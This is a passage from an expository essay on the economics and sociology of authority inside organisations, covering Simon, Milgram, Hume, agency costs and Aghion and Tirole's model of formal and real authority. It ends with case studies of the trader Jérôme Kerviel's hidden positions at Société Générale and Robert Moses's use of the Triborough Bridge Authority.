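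For example, suppose that a company hires a technician for a day when one of two machines will break down, with each equally likely to do so. Repairing the broken machine is worth $500 to the company, and servicing the other is worth $300. The technician's effort costs him $150 on the first machine and $170 on the second. If they sign a sales contract for the first machine, the company expects $400 of value, and the expected joint gain is $250. Under an employment contract, the company can wait until morning and send him to the broken machine. It then gets $500 of value at an average cost to him of $160, for an expected joint gain of $340. Both sides can therefore do better with the employment contract if they agree on a suitable wage.

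A third task, cleaning a chemical tank without protective clothing, would be worth $550 to the company and cost the technician $900. If the contract allowed it, the company would order it every day, because the wage is fixed and the cost falls on him. He would want at least $900 to sign such a contract, and the company would pay no more than $550, so both do better if they leave the tank out. Simon thus derives limits on authority from the interests of the people who agree to it, without appealing to law or morality.

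The area of acceptance limits leverage. Suppose the division manager has $500,000 of her own, and the company's payroll for her division is $60 million a year. Her leverage over labour within the area is 120. But suppose she wants all 1,000 employees to spend a Saturday handing out leaflets for a friend who is running for the city council. This has nothing to do with their jobs, and they ask for $200 each. Each Saturday costs her $200,000, so she can afford only two. Her leverage is 1 for orders outside the area, because she has to pay for obedience with her own money. The man with $1 million in the bank could pay for five Saturdays, so he is more powerful than she is for this purpose.

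She could widen the area by offering higher wages, but the company would pay for them, and its directors would probably ask why the contracts mention leaflets.

The cap applies to what an office-holder orders, not why she orders it. If she tells the purchasing department to buy steel from her brother's firm, the order looks like any other change of supplier. The clerks may carry it out without knowing about her brother, or without thinking it their business. An office-holder who wants to use her authority for herself therefore does best to pursue ends she can reach through ordinary orders.

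### The objection that employers have no authority

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that an employer has no more power to give orders than any party to a market contract. In their view, an employer who tells a secretary to type one letter and not another is doing the same thing as a customer who tells his grocer to sell him tuna and not bread. If dissatisfied, either can stop buying or sue. They saw the secretary's apparent obedience as part of a contract that the two sides keep renegotiating.

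They were right that an employee can refuse and leave. Three replies nevertheless point to real differences between her and the grocer.

In *A Legal Basis for the Firm* (1988), Scott Masten points out that American courts hold employees to duties of obedience and loyalty that they do not impose on independent suppliers. An employee who refuses a reasonable instruction within her job breaks her obligations, but a grocer breaks no such duty by refusing to stock a customer's favourite tuna.

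Another reply follows from Hart and Moore's account of ownership. A customer who leaves the grocer deprives him only of that customer's business, and the grocer keeps his shop and other customers. An employer who dismisses the secretary keeps the office, the equipment and the colleagues she worked with, and can replace her. If her skills are worth more in that office than elsewhere, she has a strong reason to do as he asks.

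The last reply is that an employee who is dismissed can lose much more than a grocer who loses a customer. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued that employers who cannot watch their workers perfectly will pay more than workers could get elsewhere, and that the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. If the secretary earns $60,000, spends four months out of work and then finds a job at $55,000, she loses $20,000 in pay during those months and $5,000 a year afterwards. The grocer might lose a few hundred dollars a year in profit when one customer leaves.

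The replies based on ownership and job loss explain employees' obedience by their interests, which is consistent with a good part of what Alchian and Demsetz claimed. Only the legal reply includes something like Weber's duty to obey, but few secretaries know the case law that establishes it.

Even if every order is really an offer under a contract, a manager still has borrowed power, because the contract is with the company and she can use a bargaining position that she does not own. But if orders are only offers, her staff will obey only as long as the company makes it worth their while, and legitimacy adds little. Experiments can test this by removing the reward.

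### Experiments on who gives the order

In the studies collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the psychologist Stanley Milgram paid each participant a small sum for coming to the laboratory and told him it was his to keep whatever happened afterwards, so he could refuse orders without losing the money. An experimenter then told the participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

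In one variation of his obedience experiment, Milgram changed who gave the orders. The experimenter explained the procedure without saying how strong the shocks should be, then left the room after a staged telephone call. An actor posing as a participant assigned to record times then proposed raising the voltage after each mistake, and insisted when the real participant objected. The orders were much the same, and nobody's pay depended on obeying in either version, but only 4 of 20 participants (20 per cent) went to 450 volts, compared with 65 per cent when the experimenter gave the orders.

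This result is hard to reconcile with the view that obedience is only a continuing bargain. But the variation changed more than the right to give orders. The experimenter was also more likely to know whether the shocks were dangerous, so participants may have trusted his knowledge rather than his position. Later researchers who examined Milgram's records found that many participants had doubted that the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. The variation had 20 participants, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

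*Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), by Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman, describes an experiment in Uganda that came closer to varying legitimacy alone. In the experiment, 1,543 farmers played a game in groups. Each received some money and could keep it or put it into a common fund that benefited the whole group. In some groups, one member became a monitor who could punish others for giving too little. Some of these groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. The monitors had the same powers, and neither method gave them any special knowledge of the game.

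Farmers gave more with a monitor than without one, and more under an elected monitor than under one picked by lottery. An election may choose more respected or more determined people, so some of the difference could come from who the monitors were. Still, the result suggests that people respond to how someone got a position as well as to what she can do to them. However, the farmers were deciding how much to give, not whether to obey a direct order. The result also fits Weber's fourth ground, the will of the ruled, better than it fits the position of the division manager, since her staff did not elect her.

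Milgram also found that obedience depends heavily on what other people do. In another variation, the participant worked alongside two actors posing as participants, who both refused to continue partway through. Only 4 of 40 real participants went to 450 volts. The experimenter had the same position, gave the same orders and stayed in the room throughout.

### Obeying because others will

David Hume thought this dependence was the basis of all government. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many, even though the many are always stronger. He wrote that a tyrant's own strength does not reach far, and that any further power must rest on our own opinion or on what we presume other people's opinion to be. Treiber reads Weber's sociology of rule as an answer to Hume's question. On this reading, the few govern by organising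 a staff and justifying their rule as legitimate.

Hume's remark about the presumed opinion of others implies that everyone may obey a ruler whom nobody thinks legitimate, as long as each person expects the rest to obey.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 subjects and can punish at most ten of them a month. A subject gains $100 by disobeying and loses $5,000 if the ruler punishes him. If more than ten people disobey, the ruler punishes ten of them at random.

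| Number who disobey | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Gain from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $5,000 | $100 |
| 100 | 10% | $500 | $100 |
| 500 | 2% | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $50 | $100 |

A subject does better to obey if he expects fewer than 500 people, counting himself, to disobey, and better to disobey if he expects more than 500. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. If everybody expects obedience, nobody disobeys, and the ruler governs 1,000 people without punishing anyone. If everybody expects a general revolt, all 1,000 disobey, and the ruler can do very little about it. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing his behaviour alone.

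Such power can collapse at once because it depends on each person expecting the others to obey. A public event is enough to end it if it makes each person think that most of the others are about to stop obeying, and that the others think so too. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke on live state television to a large crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to support him, and part of the crowd began to jeer. The next day the army went over to the protesters and Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled by helicopter, although his security police had about as many men as a week earlier. A firing squad shot him on 25 December.

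A ruler can make revolt much less likely by announcing whom he will punish first. Suppose he numbers his 1,000 subjects and promises to punish the ten disobedient ones with the lowest numbers. Subjects 1 to 10 are certain to suffer if they disobey, so they obey. Subjects 11 to 20 see that this puts them first in line for punishment, so they obey as well. The same reasoning applies to each later group, so general revolt is no longer an equilibrium. The threat works only if each subject trusts the people ahead of him to reason in the same way and believes that the ruler's men will carry out the punishments.

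Legitimacy can have the same effect. If 501 of the 1,000 subjects obey because they think they should, at most 499 can disobey. The expected punishment is then slightly more than $100, so even subjects who don't care about the ruler's rights are better off obeying. Some people's sense of duty thus makes the threat of punishment stronger for the rest, and a small force can control the unwilling as long as enough others are willing. In the thousand-person division, the 90 per cent who accept the manager's authority also help to make the other 10 per cent obey.

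Talcott Parsons, who translated Weber, compared this kind of power with bank credit in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963). A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit with it, so it stays solvent only while they don't all ask for it back at once. Force is like the bank's reserve, and the ruler in the example has a reserve of 1 per cent. Leaders make more commitments than they could enforce at once, and a loss of confidence works like a run on the bank. Parsons also used the comparison to argue that power is not a fixed sum. Just as lending lets a community do more with the money it has, trust in its leaders lets them organise things that they could not have forced on people one at a time.

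A ruler cannot carry out punishments alone, so the obedience of those who carry them out also needs explaining. Hume observed that a Roman emperor might drive his helpless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. Weber similarly argued that a chief whose staff share his interests may be able to drop any pretence of legitimacy towards the people they rule, but that the basis of his authority over the staff still matters.

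In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson asked what keeps a leader's supporters loyal. A leader attracts supporters by promising to reward them once he is in power. But then he needs them less and is tempted to keep the rewards for himself. If they foresee this, they won't fight for him. Myerson's solution is a court or council where the supporters meet regularly. If the leader cheats one of them, the others will find out and can all abandon him together. The council makes it easier for them to bring him down, but it also makes his promises believable, so a leader is stronger with a council than without one.

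The division manager's authority is much less likely to collapse than Ceaușescu's, because if her staff all ignored her, she could turn to her superiors, who could go to court or hire replacements. The company might be able to replace only ten people a month without stopping production, which puts it in the same position as the ruler with 1,000 subjects. But employees who revolted against the manager would have to defeat the company as well. A strike is an attempt to do that, and a union's strike ballot helps by showing each employee how many of the others are ready to walk out.

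A division head's superiors can end her authority more quickly than any strike could. If they tell the staff that she no longer runs the division, each employee will expect the others to stop obeying her and will stop too, even if most of them still think she was good at the job.

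## How much freedom owners leave to those in charge

The division manager's superiors can dismiss her quickly, but they can't easily tell whether she is spending the budget as the owners would wish. The estimate of $2.7 million for her capital equivalent assumed that she could use 1 per cent of the budget for her own ends. Whether that guess is reasonable depends on how much she would lose by making a selfish decision and how much her superiors know about what she is doing.

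### What a small stake does

To study the effect of a small stake, Jensen and Meckling considered an owner who sells part of her company and keeps running it. A sole owner who spends $100,000 of the company's money on a grander office bears the whole cost, because her company is then worth $100,000 less. If she has sold 90 per cent of the shares, she bears $10,000 and the other shareholders bear $90,000. In general, she bears the cost of what she takes from the company in proportion to the share she still owns.

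Suppose a manager could spend $100,000 of company money on each of four things, with their value to her in parentheses: the office ($120,000), a donation to an orchestra she likes ($80,000), an overpriced contract for a friend ($50,000) and a company flat ($20,000). As sole owner, she buys only the office. With 60 per cent of the shares, she also makes the donation, which now costs her $60,000. With 10 per cent, she buys all four, because each costs her only $10,000. The donation, contract and flat together cost the company $300,000 and are worth $150,000 to her.

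If the people who buy her shares expect this, they will pay only for their part of a company worth $300,000 less. The founder then bears the entire loss, and her benefits make up for only half of it. Jensen and Meckling conclude that she will sell only if having the cash for other purposes is worth more to her than this net loss.

She would therefore like to promise buyers that she won't spend the $300,000, but they have no reason to believe her. An auditor who charged her $40,000 and prevented all three purchases would leave her $110,000 better off. Her payment would be a bonding cost. If the other shareholders hired the auditor, his fee would be a monitoring cost. If he overlooked the flat, the $100,000 it cost the company would be a residual loss. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss the agency costs.

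A grander office costs a division manager nothing if she never owned shares in the company, unless a superior objects. The company can offer her a lower salary to allow for this, but it will base the reduction on the perks it expects managers to take, and she can still take more.

Jensen and Meckling doubted that perks were the most important source of conflict between owners and managers. They thought the main problem was probably that a manager whose stake in the company falls has less incentive to look for profitable ventures, which takes effort and may require her to learn about new technology. An auditor can detect a perk, such as a flat paid for by the company, much more easily than a failure to look for ventures.

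### What chief executives stand to lose

Owners can give a manager a stake by paying her in shares or linking her pay to results. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that the wealth of American chief executives changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting their pay, options, shares and risk of dismissal. At that rate, a chief executive who wasted $10 million of the shareholders' money would lose $32,500.

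Most of this small incentive came from shares, although most chief executives held only a trivial fraction of their company's stock. In *CEO Incentives* (1990), an article for managers, the same two economists added that chief executives' total pay varied no more than ordinary employees' pay. They suspected that political pressure inside and outside companies stopped boards from linking pay more closely to results.

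More recent figures are higher. Clementi and Cooley (2023), in *CEO Compensation*, applied Jensen and Murphy's approach to data on 8,630 chief executives from 1994 to 2020 and found a median change of $15 per $1,000, equivalent to owning 1.5 per cent of the company. The figure fell from $17 before 2008 to $13 afterwards. Because the samples and methods differ, the figures don't show exactly how much incentives rose after Jensen and Murphy's study. Clementi and Cooley counted only options that would have paid something if exercised at once, which they think makes their estimates too high.

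Over the same period, the median chief executive's share of the company's stock fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The records behind this figure are patchy before 2008, but Clementi and Cooley found a similar decline with a measure that covered every year.

The amount a chief executive loses for every $1,000 that shareholders lose is a good guide to how tempting perks are. At a rate of $15, wasting $20 million on a private jet would cost him about $300,000, whatever the company's size. For decisions that affect the whole company, his gain from a 1 per cent rise in its value may be a more useful measure. Clementi and Cooley put this at about $160,000 for the median chief executive, but gains and losses are far from symmetrical. In the smallest companies, a 1 per cent gain for shareholders went with an extra $217,000 for the chief executive, while a 1 per cent loss cost him only $43,000.

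Suppose these estimates hold and a small company takes a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower its value by 10 per cent. The shareholders gain nothing on average. The chief executive would gain $2.17 million or lose $430,000, so he gains $870,000 on average. He might therefore take risks that a sole owner would avoid.

Paying managers in shares can also tie their wealth to the company's performance less closely than it appears to. Many boards set pay based on what similar companies pay, regardless of performance. A chief executive who is granted $5 million of shares a year gets 100,000 shares when the price is $50 and 200,000 after it has fallen to $25, so he receives a larger part of the company after a bad year. Ferrari, Jain and colleagues (2024) found in *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* that this practice makes chief executives' wealth less sensitive to share prices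 in the long run, even though the larger grants strengthen their short-term incentives.

Some evidence suggests that pay has helped align managers' interests with owners'. Frydman and Saks (2010) found in *Executive Compensation* that the wealth of top officers at large companies was sensitive to company performance for most of the period from 1936 to 2005. But a manager can respond to such incentives and still bear far less of the cost of her decisions than a sole owner, who loses $1,000 when the company loses $1,000. Because pay doesn't fully align her interests with theirs, owners also have to supervise her.

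### Formal and real authority

Supervision requires knowledge, and a manager often knows more about her division than her superiors do. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drawing on Weber's official who owns nothing but has considerable control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision. A superior who has the right to reject every project but approves whatever the manager proposes, because he knows too little to choose for himself, has formal authority without real authority.

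In the model, the division manager and her superior can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look the same to both. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the manager some private benefit, such as a perk, a new skill, a chance to show her ability, or less work. Neither would pick a project at random, because at least one would be too bad for him, and at least one too bad for her, to risk it.

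The superior's favourite project earns him a profit of *B*, and the manager's favourite gives her a benefit of *b*. If they carry out her favourite, his expected profit is *αB*, and if they carry out his, her expected benefit is *βb*. Aghion and Tirole call *α* and *β* congruence parameters, and both are above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* and *β* both equal the probability that the superior and the manager have the same favourite.

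The superior and the manager can both investigate. The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project would bring, and otherwise learns nothing. The manager's probability of learning this is *e*. Raising either probability takes effort, and each increase takes more effort than the last. After both have investigated, the manager makes a recommendation and the superior decides.

If the superior has learned the payoffs, he chooses his own favourite, whatever she recommends. If he hasn't and she has, she recommends her favourite, and he accepts because he expects *αB* from it and nothing from doing nothing. If neither has learned anything, they carry out no project. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

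superior: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − cost of his effort

manager: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of her effort

The manager has real authority when she knows the payoffs and her superior doesn't. The probability of this is (1 − *E*)*e*.

### Why supervision counts twice

The manager chooses *e* by weighing the cost of more effort against the benefit, which is *b* multiplied by the chance that her superior won't know enough to overrule her. Suppose that her effort costs *ce*²/2, where *c* is a constant. The cost of a little more effort is then *ce* and the benefit is (1 − *E*)*b*, so she chooses:

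*e* = (*b*/*c*)(1 − *E*)

If *b*/*c* is 0.8, then *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*). The table shows what happens if the superior's chance of learning the payoffs falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Superior's chance of learning (*E*) | Manager's chance of learning (*e*) | Superior's choice prevails | Manager's choice prevails | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 10% | 65% | 25% |

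Her real authority more than triples, from 0.20 to 0.65, because *E* affects it in two ways. A superior who knows less can overrule her less often, which alone would raise her real authority to 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. She also works harder to find a good project when she expects to get her way, which raises it further, to 0.65. In this example, the product (1 − *E*)*e* equals 0.8(1 − *E*)².

The superior doesn't necessarily lose by knowing less. If *α* is 0.9, his expected profit is 0.68*B* in both rows, because the manager's extra effort makes up for the superior's loss of control over decisions. He also saves most of the effort of investigating. If *α* is 0.5, his expected profit falls from 0.60*B* to 0.42*B*, so he gains only if the effort he saves is worth more than the lost profit.

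More supervision makes the manager work less in this model, whereas it made the founder with the company flat behave better. Aghion and Tirole explain that in the usual models of monitoring, everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. An auditor can look for it, and the risk of being caught deters the agent. When nobody knows yet which project is best, the superior wants the manager to search for it, but the manager has less reason to search if the superior is likely to ignore the findings.

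### Giving up the right to decide

The superior could also give the manager formal authority, so that he can't overrule her even when he knows better. If she knows the payoffs, she then carries out her favourite project. If only he knows them, he suggests his favourite and she accepts. The expected payoffs become:

superior: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − cost of his effort

manager: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − cost of her effort

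She investigates more and he investigates less. Suppose that his costs also rise with the square of his effort, at a rate that makes him choose *E* = 0.5 when he keeps the right to decide and *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If he gives her the right instead, *E* falls to 0.17 and *e* rises from 0.40 to 0.73. After his costs he can expect 0.39*B*, compared with 0.40*B* if he keeps the right. If *α* and *β* are both 0.6, he can expect 0.45*B* from giving up the right and 0.43*B* from keeping it. A small difference in how far their interests agree can therefore change who should have formal authority.

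Delegation can also make a job more attractive, which lets the employer pay less. Aghion and Tirole show that, if effort doesn't depend on who has the right to decide, the superior should keep the decisions that matter more to him and delegate those that matter more to the manager. For example, an employee cares a good deal about choosing her own clothes and hairstyle, while her employer usually cares little. Aghion and Tirole find the same pattern inside companies, where divisions commonly decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment. Headquarters keeps long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, where one division's choice could hurt the others.

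### What loosens supervision

A superior who keeps formal authority may still leave the manager a lot of real authority, often because he is overloaded. Suppose the superior in the last example, with *α* at 0.5, takes charge of four identical divisions instead of one and divides his attention evenly. His chance of learning the payoffs in each division falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and each manager's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.65. If he instead concentrated on one division and ignored the others, the manager he watched would show little initiative, and the rest would have even more freedom.

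In Aghion and Tirole's model, it is always optimal for a superior to be somewhat overloaded. The last division he takes on would lose the company money if the managers' effort stayed the same, because it strains his attention. But all the managers work harder when they know he has little time to interfere. Promising to check on them less wouldn't have the same effect, because he would break the promise whenever he had something to gain by checking.

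Urgency helps the manager because checking takes time. If a new product will sell for 24 months before a rival replaces it, two months of checking cost a twelfth of the profit. If it will sell for only four months, they cost half. The superior will therefore check urgent proposals less thoroughly, and may approve them unchecked if he trusts the manager enough. A manager whose project suits her better than it suits the company might submit it late on purpose, but Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who notices the delay may suspect that something is wrong.

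Lenient rules have a similar effect. Suppose the manager can start projects without approval, and stopping one costs the company $3 million. A superior who finds a project that would have earned $2 million more will leave hers alone, because switching is worthwhile only if it gains more than $3 million. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take power back from a president but has such serious drawbacks that legislatures seldom try it.

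A superior who knows enough to overrule a manager can also hold back to protect his reputation. If he overruled managers whenever he knew of a slightly better project, they would stop looking for projects. A patient superior with many subordinates may do better to become known for intervening only when a project would lose money. He would not have this reason to hold back if he dealt with one manager only once.

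Having several superiors may increase or reduce the manager's freedom. Suppose an inquiry costing $50,000 would save a company $1 million. A sole owner would pay for it. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, who held 0.34 per cent of the stock, would have gained only $3,400, so he would have waited for somebody else to pay. But several people who each check a little can sometimes find out more than one person who checks a lot. If superiors want different things, the manager may be able to play them off against each other. If each can veto her projects, however, she may get fewer approved.

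A manager may also be able to influence how much her superior knows. Before the two of them investigate, she may have information that would make his search easier. She can expect *βb* if he learns the payoffs and *eb* if he doesn't, so she gains by informing him only if *β* is greater than *e*. Suppose *β* is 0.5. When he supervises her closely, *e* is 0.40 and she does better to share what she knows. When he is overloaded, *e* is 0.72, so the lighter supervision gives her a reason to withhold it.

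### Why real authority is not licence

In the model, real authority gives the manager only limited freedom, because her superior accepts her proposals only when he expects to gain from them. Suppose he knows only that a proposal will either earn the company $10 million or lose it $5 million. He should approve it if he thinks the chance of success is better than one in three. If he begins to suspect that the manager picks projects to enrich her brother, he may think the chance is lower than that and reject everything she proposes. She would then lose her real authority, even if he had learned nothing more about the projects themselves.

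Aghion and Tirole assume in their basic model that even a project chosen to suit the manager never loses money for her superior. They note that if some of her possible projects would lose money, and she can prove which ones, her superior can refuse to approve anything until she has ruled those out. He can do this without knowing which project is best. They also assume that where a manager could impose very bad decisions, her superior will keep the right to stop her.

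Companies commonly build checks on managers into their procedures. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations control agency problems by having some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. A division manager can propose and build a new plant, for example, but someone else has to approve it and review the results. When supervision loosens, approval may become a formality, though the approver can start asking questions again.

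The simplest version of the model also gives an estimate of the manager's discretion. In that version, her favourite project differs from her superior's with probability 1 − *α*. The probability that she gets a project that suits her and earns him nothing is therefore:

(1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *α*)

This comes to 32 per cent with light supervision (*E* = 0.1) and *α* at 0.5, and 10 per cent with closer supervision (*E* = 0.5). With light supervision and *α* at 0.9, it is only 6 per cent, although she has real authority over 65 per cent of decisions in that case too.

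These percentages apply only to decisions about new projects. Most of the manager's $100 million goes on wages, steel and other costs she can't easily change. If $3 million goes to new projects, all of similar size, a discretion of 32 per cent lets her steer a little under $1 million a year, which is about the 1 per cent of her budget used to calculate her capital equivalent. If *α* were 0.9, she could steer less than $200,000. The numbers are invented, but they show that a manager can make most of the important decisions in her division and still have little power of her own.

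Performance pay can increase a manager's real authority while reducing her discretion. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a bonus for choosing the project her superior prefers gives the manager more reason to investigate and gives him less reason to check on her, so her real authority grows. But if the bonus is worth more to her than her private benefit from a different project, she always recommends his favourite, so she has a great deal of real authority but no discretion over these decisions. Aghion and Tirole think this may explain why General Electric in the 1980s left its mature businesses largely alone and relied on budgets and bonuses. Its head office was much more involved in high-technology businesses such as aircraft engines, where pay was harder to tie to results.

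### Testing the model

Real authority is hard to measure because organisation charts record only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest asking employees, looking at whom decisions benefit, or finding out whose favour people in the organisation try to win. Researchers could also count how often superiors overrule a manager, but a manager who is never overruled might be free to run her division as she pleases, or she might hold back proposals she expects them to refuse.

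Giving some people more authority than others and comparing the results avoids part of this problem. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, did this with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. These officers buy goods for public offices, and monitors must approve their purchases. Working with the provincial government, the researchers shifted authority from the monitors to some of the officers. They also introduced financial rewards for good performance.

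Officers who received more authority, without the rewards, paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality. The government gained on average, even though officers could have used their freedom to buy from friends at high prices. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, which suggests that the monitors were part of the problem. They too were agents spending the government's time and money, and their interests differed from the government's.

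The rewards had little effect except where the monitor did not delay approvals. This fits well with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the manager's benefit from finding a good project is multiplied by the chance that she can carry it out. A larger reward therefore does little to motivate a manager whose decisions are likely to be blocked.

The experiment tests the rest of the model less directly. It changed who had the formal right to decide, but the 9 per cent saving doesn't show how often officers or monitors knew which purchase was best. Officers may have searched harder for bargains because they expected their choices to stand, as the model predicts. But suppliers may also have charged less because they no longer had to wait months for a monitor's approval.

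## Legitimacy and weak oversight tested on four cases

Weber explains why the division manager's staff carry out her orders, while the principal-agent account explains why the owners leave her room to choose what to order. Her borrowed power depends on both obedience and discretion, because discretion over the budget would be useless if her staff ignored her, and even a loyal staff could do little for her own ends if the owners checked every purchase.

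Each account therefore predicts a different kind of failure. If the manager loses legitimacy, she keeps her post and her budget, but her orders stop having any effect. If the owners find out what she is doing, she loses her post even though her staff still obey her. The test cases are a French trader, a New York official, two American presidents and a Spanish conqueror. These people are famous partly because their power was very large or failed very visibly, so their cases can't show how common either failure is.

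### Kerviel's hidden positions

Jérôme Kerviel became a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale in January 2005. Three years later he bet €49 billion on a rise in European share prices, in the bank's name and with none of his own money. He used futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The buyer puts down only a deposit, so the bank did not have to pay €49 billion upfront. But it stood to gain or lose about €490 million each time the share indices moved by 1 per cent.

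His job was to take very little risk. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012), he traded warrants, a kind of option that banks sell to the public, and was supposed to balance each position with an opposite one. The eight traders on his team shared a limit of €125 million on their net position. The court found that his superiors also tolerated unbalanced bets of up to about €50 million if he closed them the same day. In January 2008, his position was 392 times the team's limit.

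Kerviel hardly needed anyone to obey him. He sent most of his orders from his own trading station, and the exchange filled them because they came from a licensed trader at a large bank. He was authorized to trade for Société Générale, and his counterparties could not see the limits of that authority. The software on his station capped the size of each order but not the daily total, so he built up the position from many small orders.

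The bank's risk department looked only at the difference between what a trader had bought and what he had sold. If he had bought €100 million of one contract and sold €90 million of another on the same index, the department counted €10 million. Kerviel entered fictitious sales to offset his real purchases, which made a very large position look small. According to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the summary of the bank's internal inquiry, he recorded 947 such trades. He gave many of them a start date well in the future, because the bank would not ask the other party to confirm such a trade until a few days before that date. He cancelled them before then and entered new ones. He knew the checks well because he had spent more than four years in the offices that processed traders' deals.

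Kerviel told the investigating magistrate that he hid his positions because someone in management would probably have made him cut them. This is very direct evidence for the principal-agent account, since his discretion lasted only as long as his superiors did not know how he was using it.

Société Générale had plenty of chances to discover Kerviel's fraud. His manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In March, Kerviel signed off on the results of his own main portfolio, and by the end of that month he had a hidden position of €5.5 billion. His new manager had no trading experience and did not check the database of the day's trades, which would have exposed the fraud. In November the exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions about his trading, citing purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. Kerviel reported €25 million of profit for 2007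 from trading on the bank's own account, but the bank's inspectors could trace only about €3 million of it to legitimate trades.

His team had broken its limit on 22 per cent of working days in 2006 and 2007. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire (2008), concluded that the limits had worked more as warnings than as binding constraints. It fined the bank €4 million for serious failings that had made the fraud possible.

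The fraud came to light through a routine calculation. On 7 January 2008 a risk report showed that eight of the fictitious trades had created a huge exposure to a single trading partner. Staff suspected an error, Kerviel cancelled the trades, and the risk department closed the matter. But the accountants' data still included the trades, and on 15 January they asked him to explain them. He gave answers that nobody understood, then named a different trading partner. On Saturday 19 January the bank contacted that partner and learned that the trades did not exist. The bank sold the real position over three days from 21 January and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the profits he had hidden in 2007.

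Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew about his trades, which they denied (Mediapart, *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate*). The criminal courts convicted him, sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the prison sentence but set aside the damages because the lower-court judges had ignored the bank's own faults (Le Club des juristes, 2016). An appeal court in Versailles then cut the damages to €1 million. Dufour (2016), in *Affaire Kerviel*, reports that the judges did not accept that the bank had instigated the trades, because Kerviel could not explain why he would then have tried so hard to hide them. But they held that the bank's faults had played a "major and decisive role", in the translation quoted in Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's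 damages to bank*.

The bank's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money for himself. He stood to gain through his bonus, which had been €60,000 for 2006. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and the bank settled on half of that. He could lose billions of euros of other people's money but could not have bought a house with it, so his capital equivalent was tiny for every purpose except betting on share prices.

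### Moses and the bondholders

Between the 1920s and 1968, Robert Moses built bridges, expressways, parks, beaches and housing in and around New York, and everybody knew he was responsible. Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker* (1974), puts the cost of these works at $27 billion in 1968 prices. Moses held as many as twelve city and state posts at once, although he never won an election. He was not rich, and even Caro, who is very critical of him, thought he wanted power, not money.

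Moses's most valuable post was the chairmanship of the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation that charged tolls. Such a corporation normally sold bonds to build a bridge, repaid them from the tolls and then handed the bridge to the government. Caro describes how Moses drafted changes to the law in 1937 that let Triborough issue new bonds before it had paid off the old ones, so it never had to close. The changes also let him borrow many times the annual toll surplus. A surplus of $4 million a year, for example, could repay about $50 million borrowed over twenty years at 5 per cent. In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced another bond sale to pay for major improvements and overdue maintenance.

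The bonds also protected Moses from politicians. The contract with the bondholders set out the authority's powers, and the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. A mayor or governor who tried to take those powers away could expect the bondholders to sue. In a state law reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, New York still promises bondholders not to build any road, bridge or tunnel that would compete with several of Triborough's crossings until the authority has repaid its bonds with interest. Bondholders wanted this promise because it made their money safer, but it also kept rivals out of Moses's territory.

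Holding many offices also helped Moses. A road might need land from the parks department, money from a toll authority and approval from the city planners, and he had a seat in each. Occasionally he could merge his organisations, as when the law printed in the New York State Senate's *§ 552-a. Consolidation* (2014) joined Triborough to the New York City Parkway Authority, which he also ran.

Moses's engineers and clerks obeyed him as the lawful head of their agencies, and many admired him. Contractors, banks and unions co-operated because he had work and fees to give them. His reputation also protected him from his superiors. In 1934 the Roosevelt administration, which was paying for much of the Triborough Bridge, tried to force him off the bridge authority's board by barring federal money for bodies whose members held city office. Newspapers and civic groups protested, and the administration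 backed down early the next year. Weber's account is mainly about subordinates, but here the public's belief that Moses deserved his post made it hard for his superiors to remove him.

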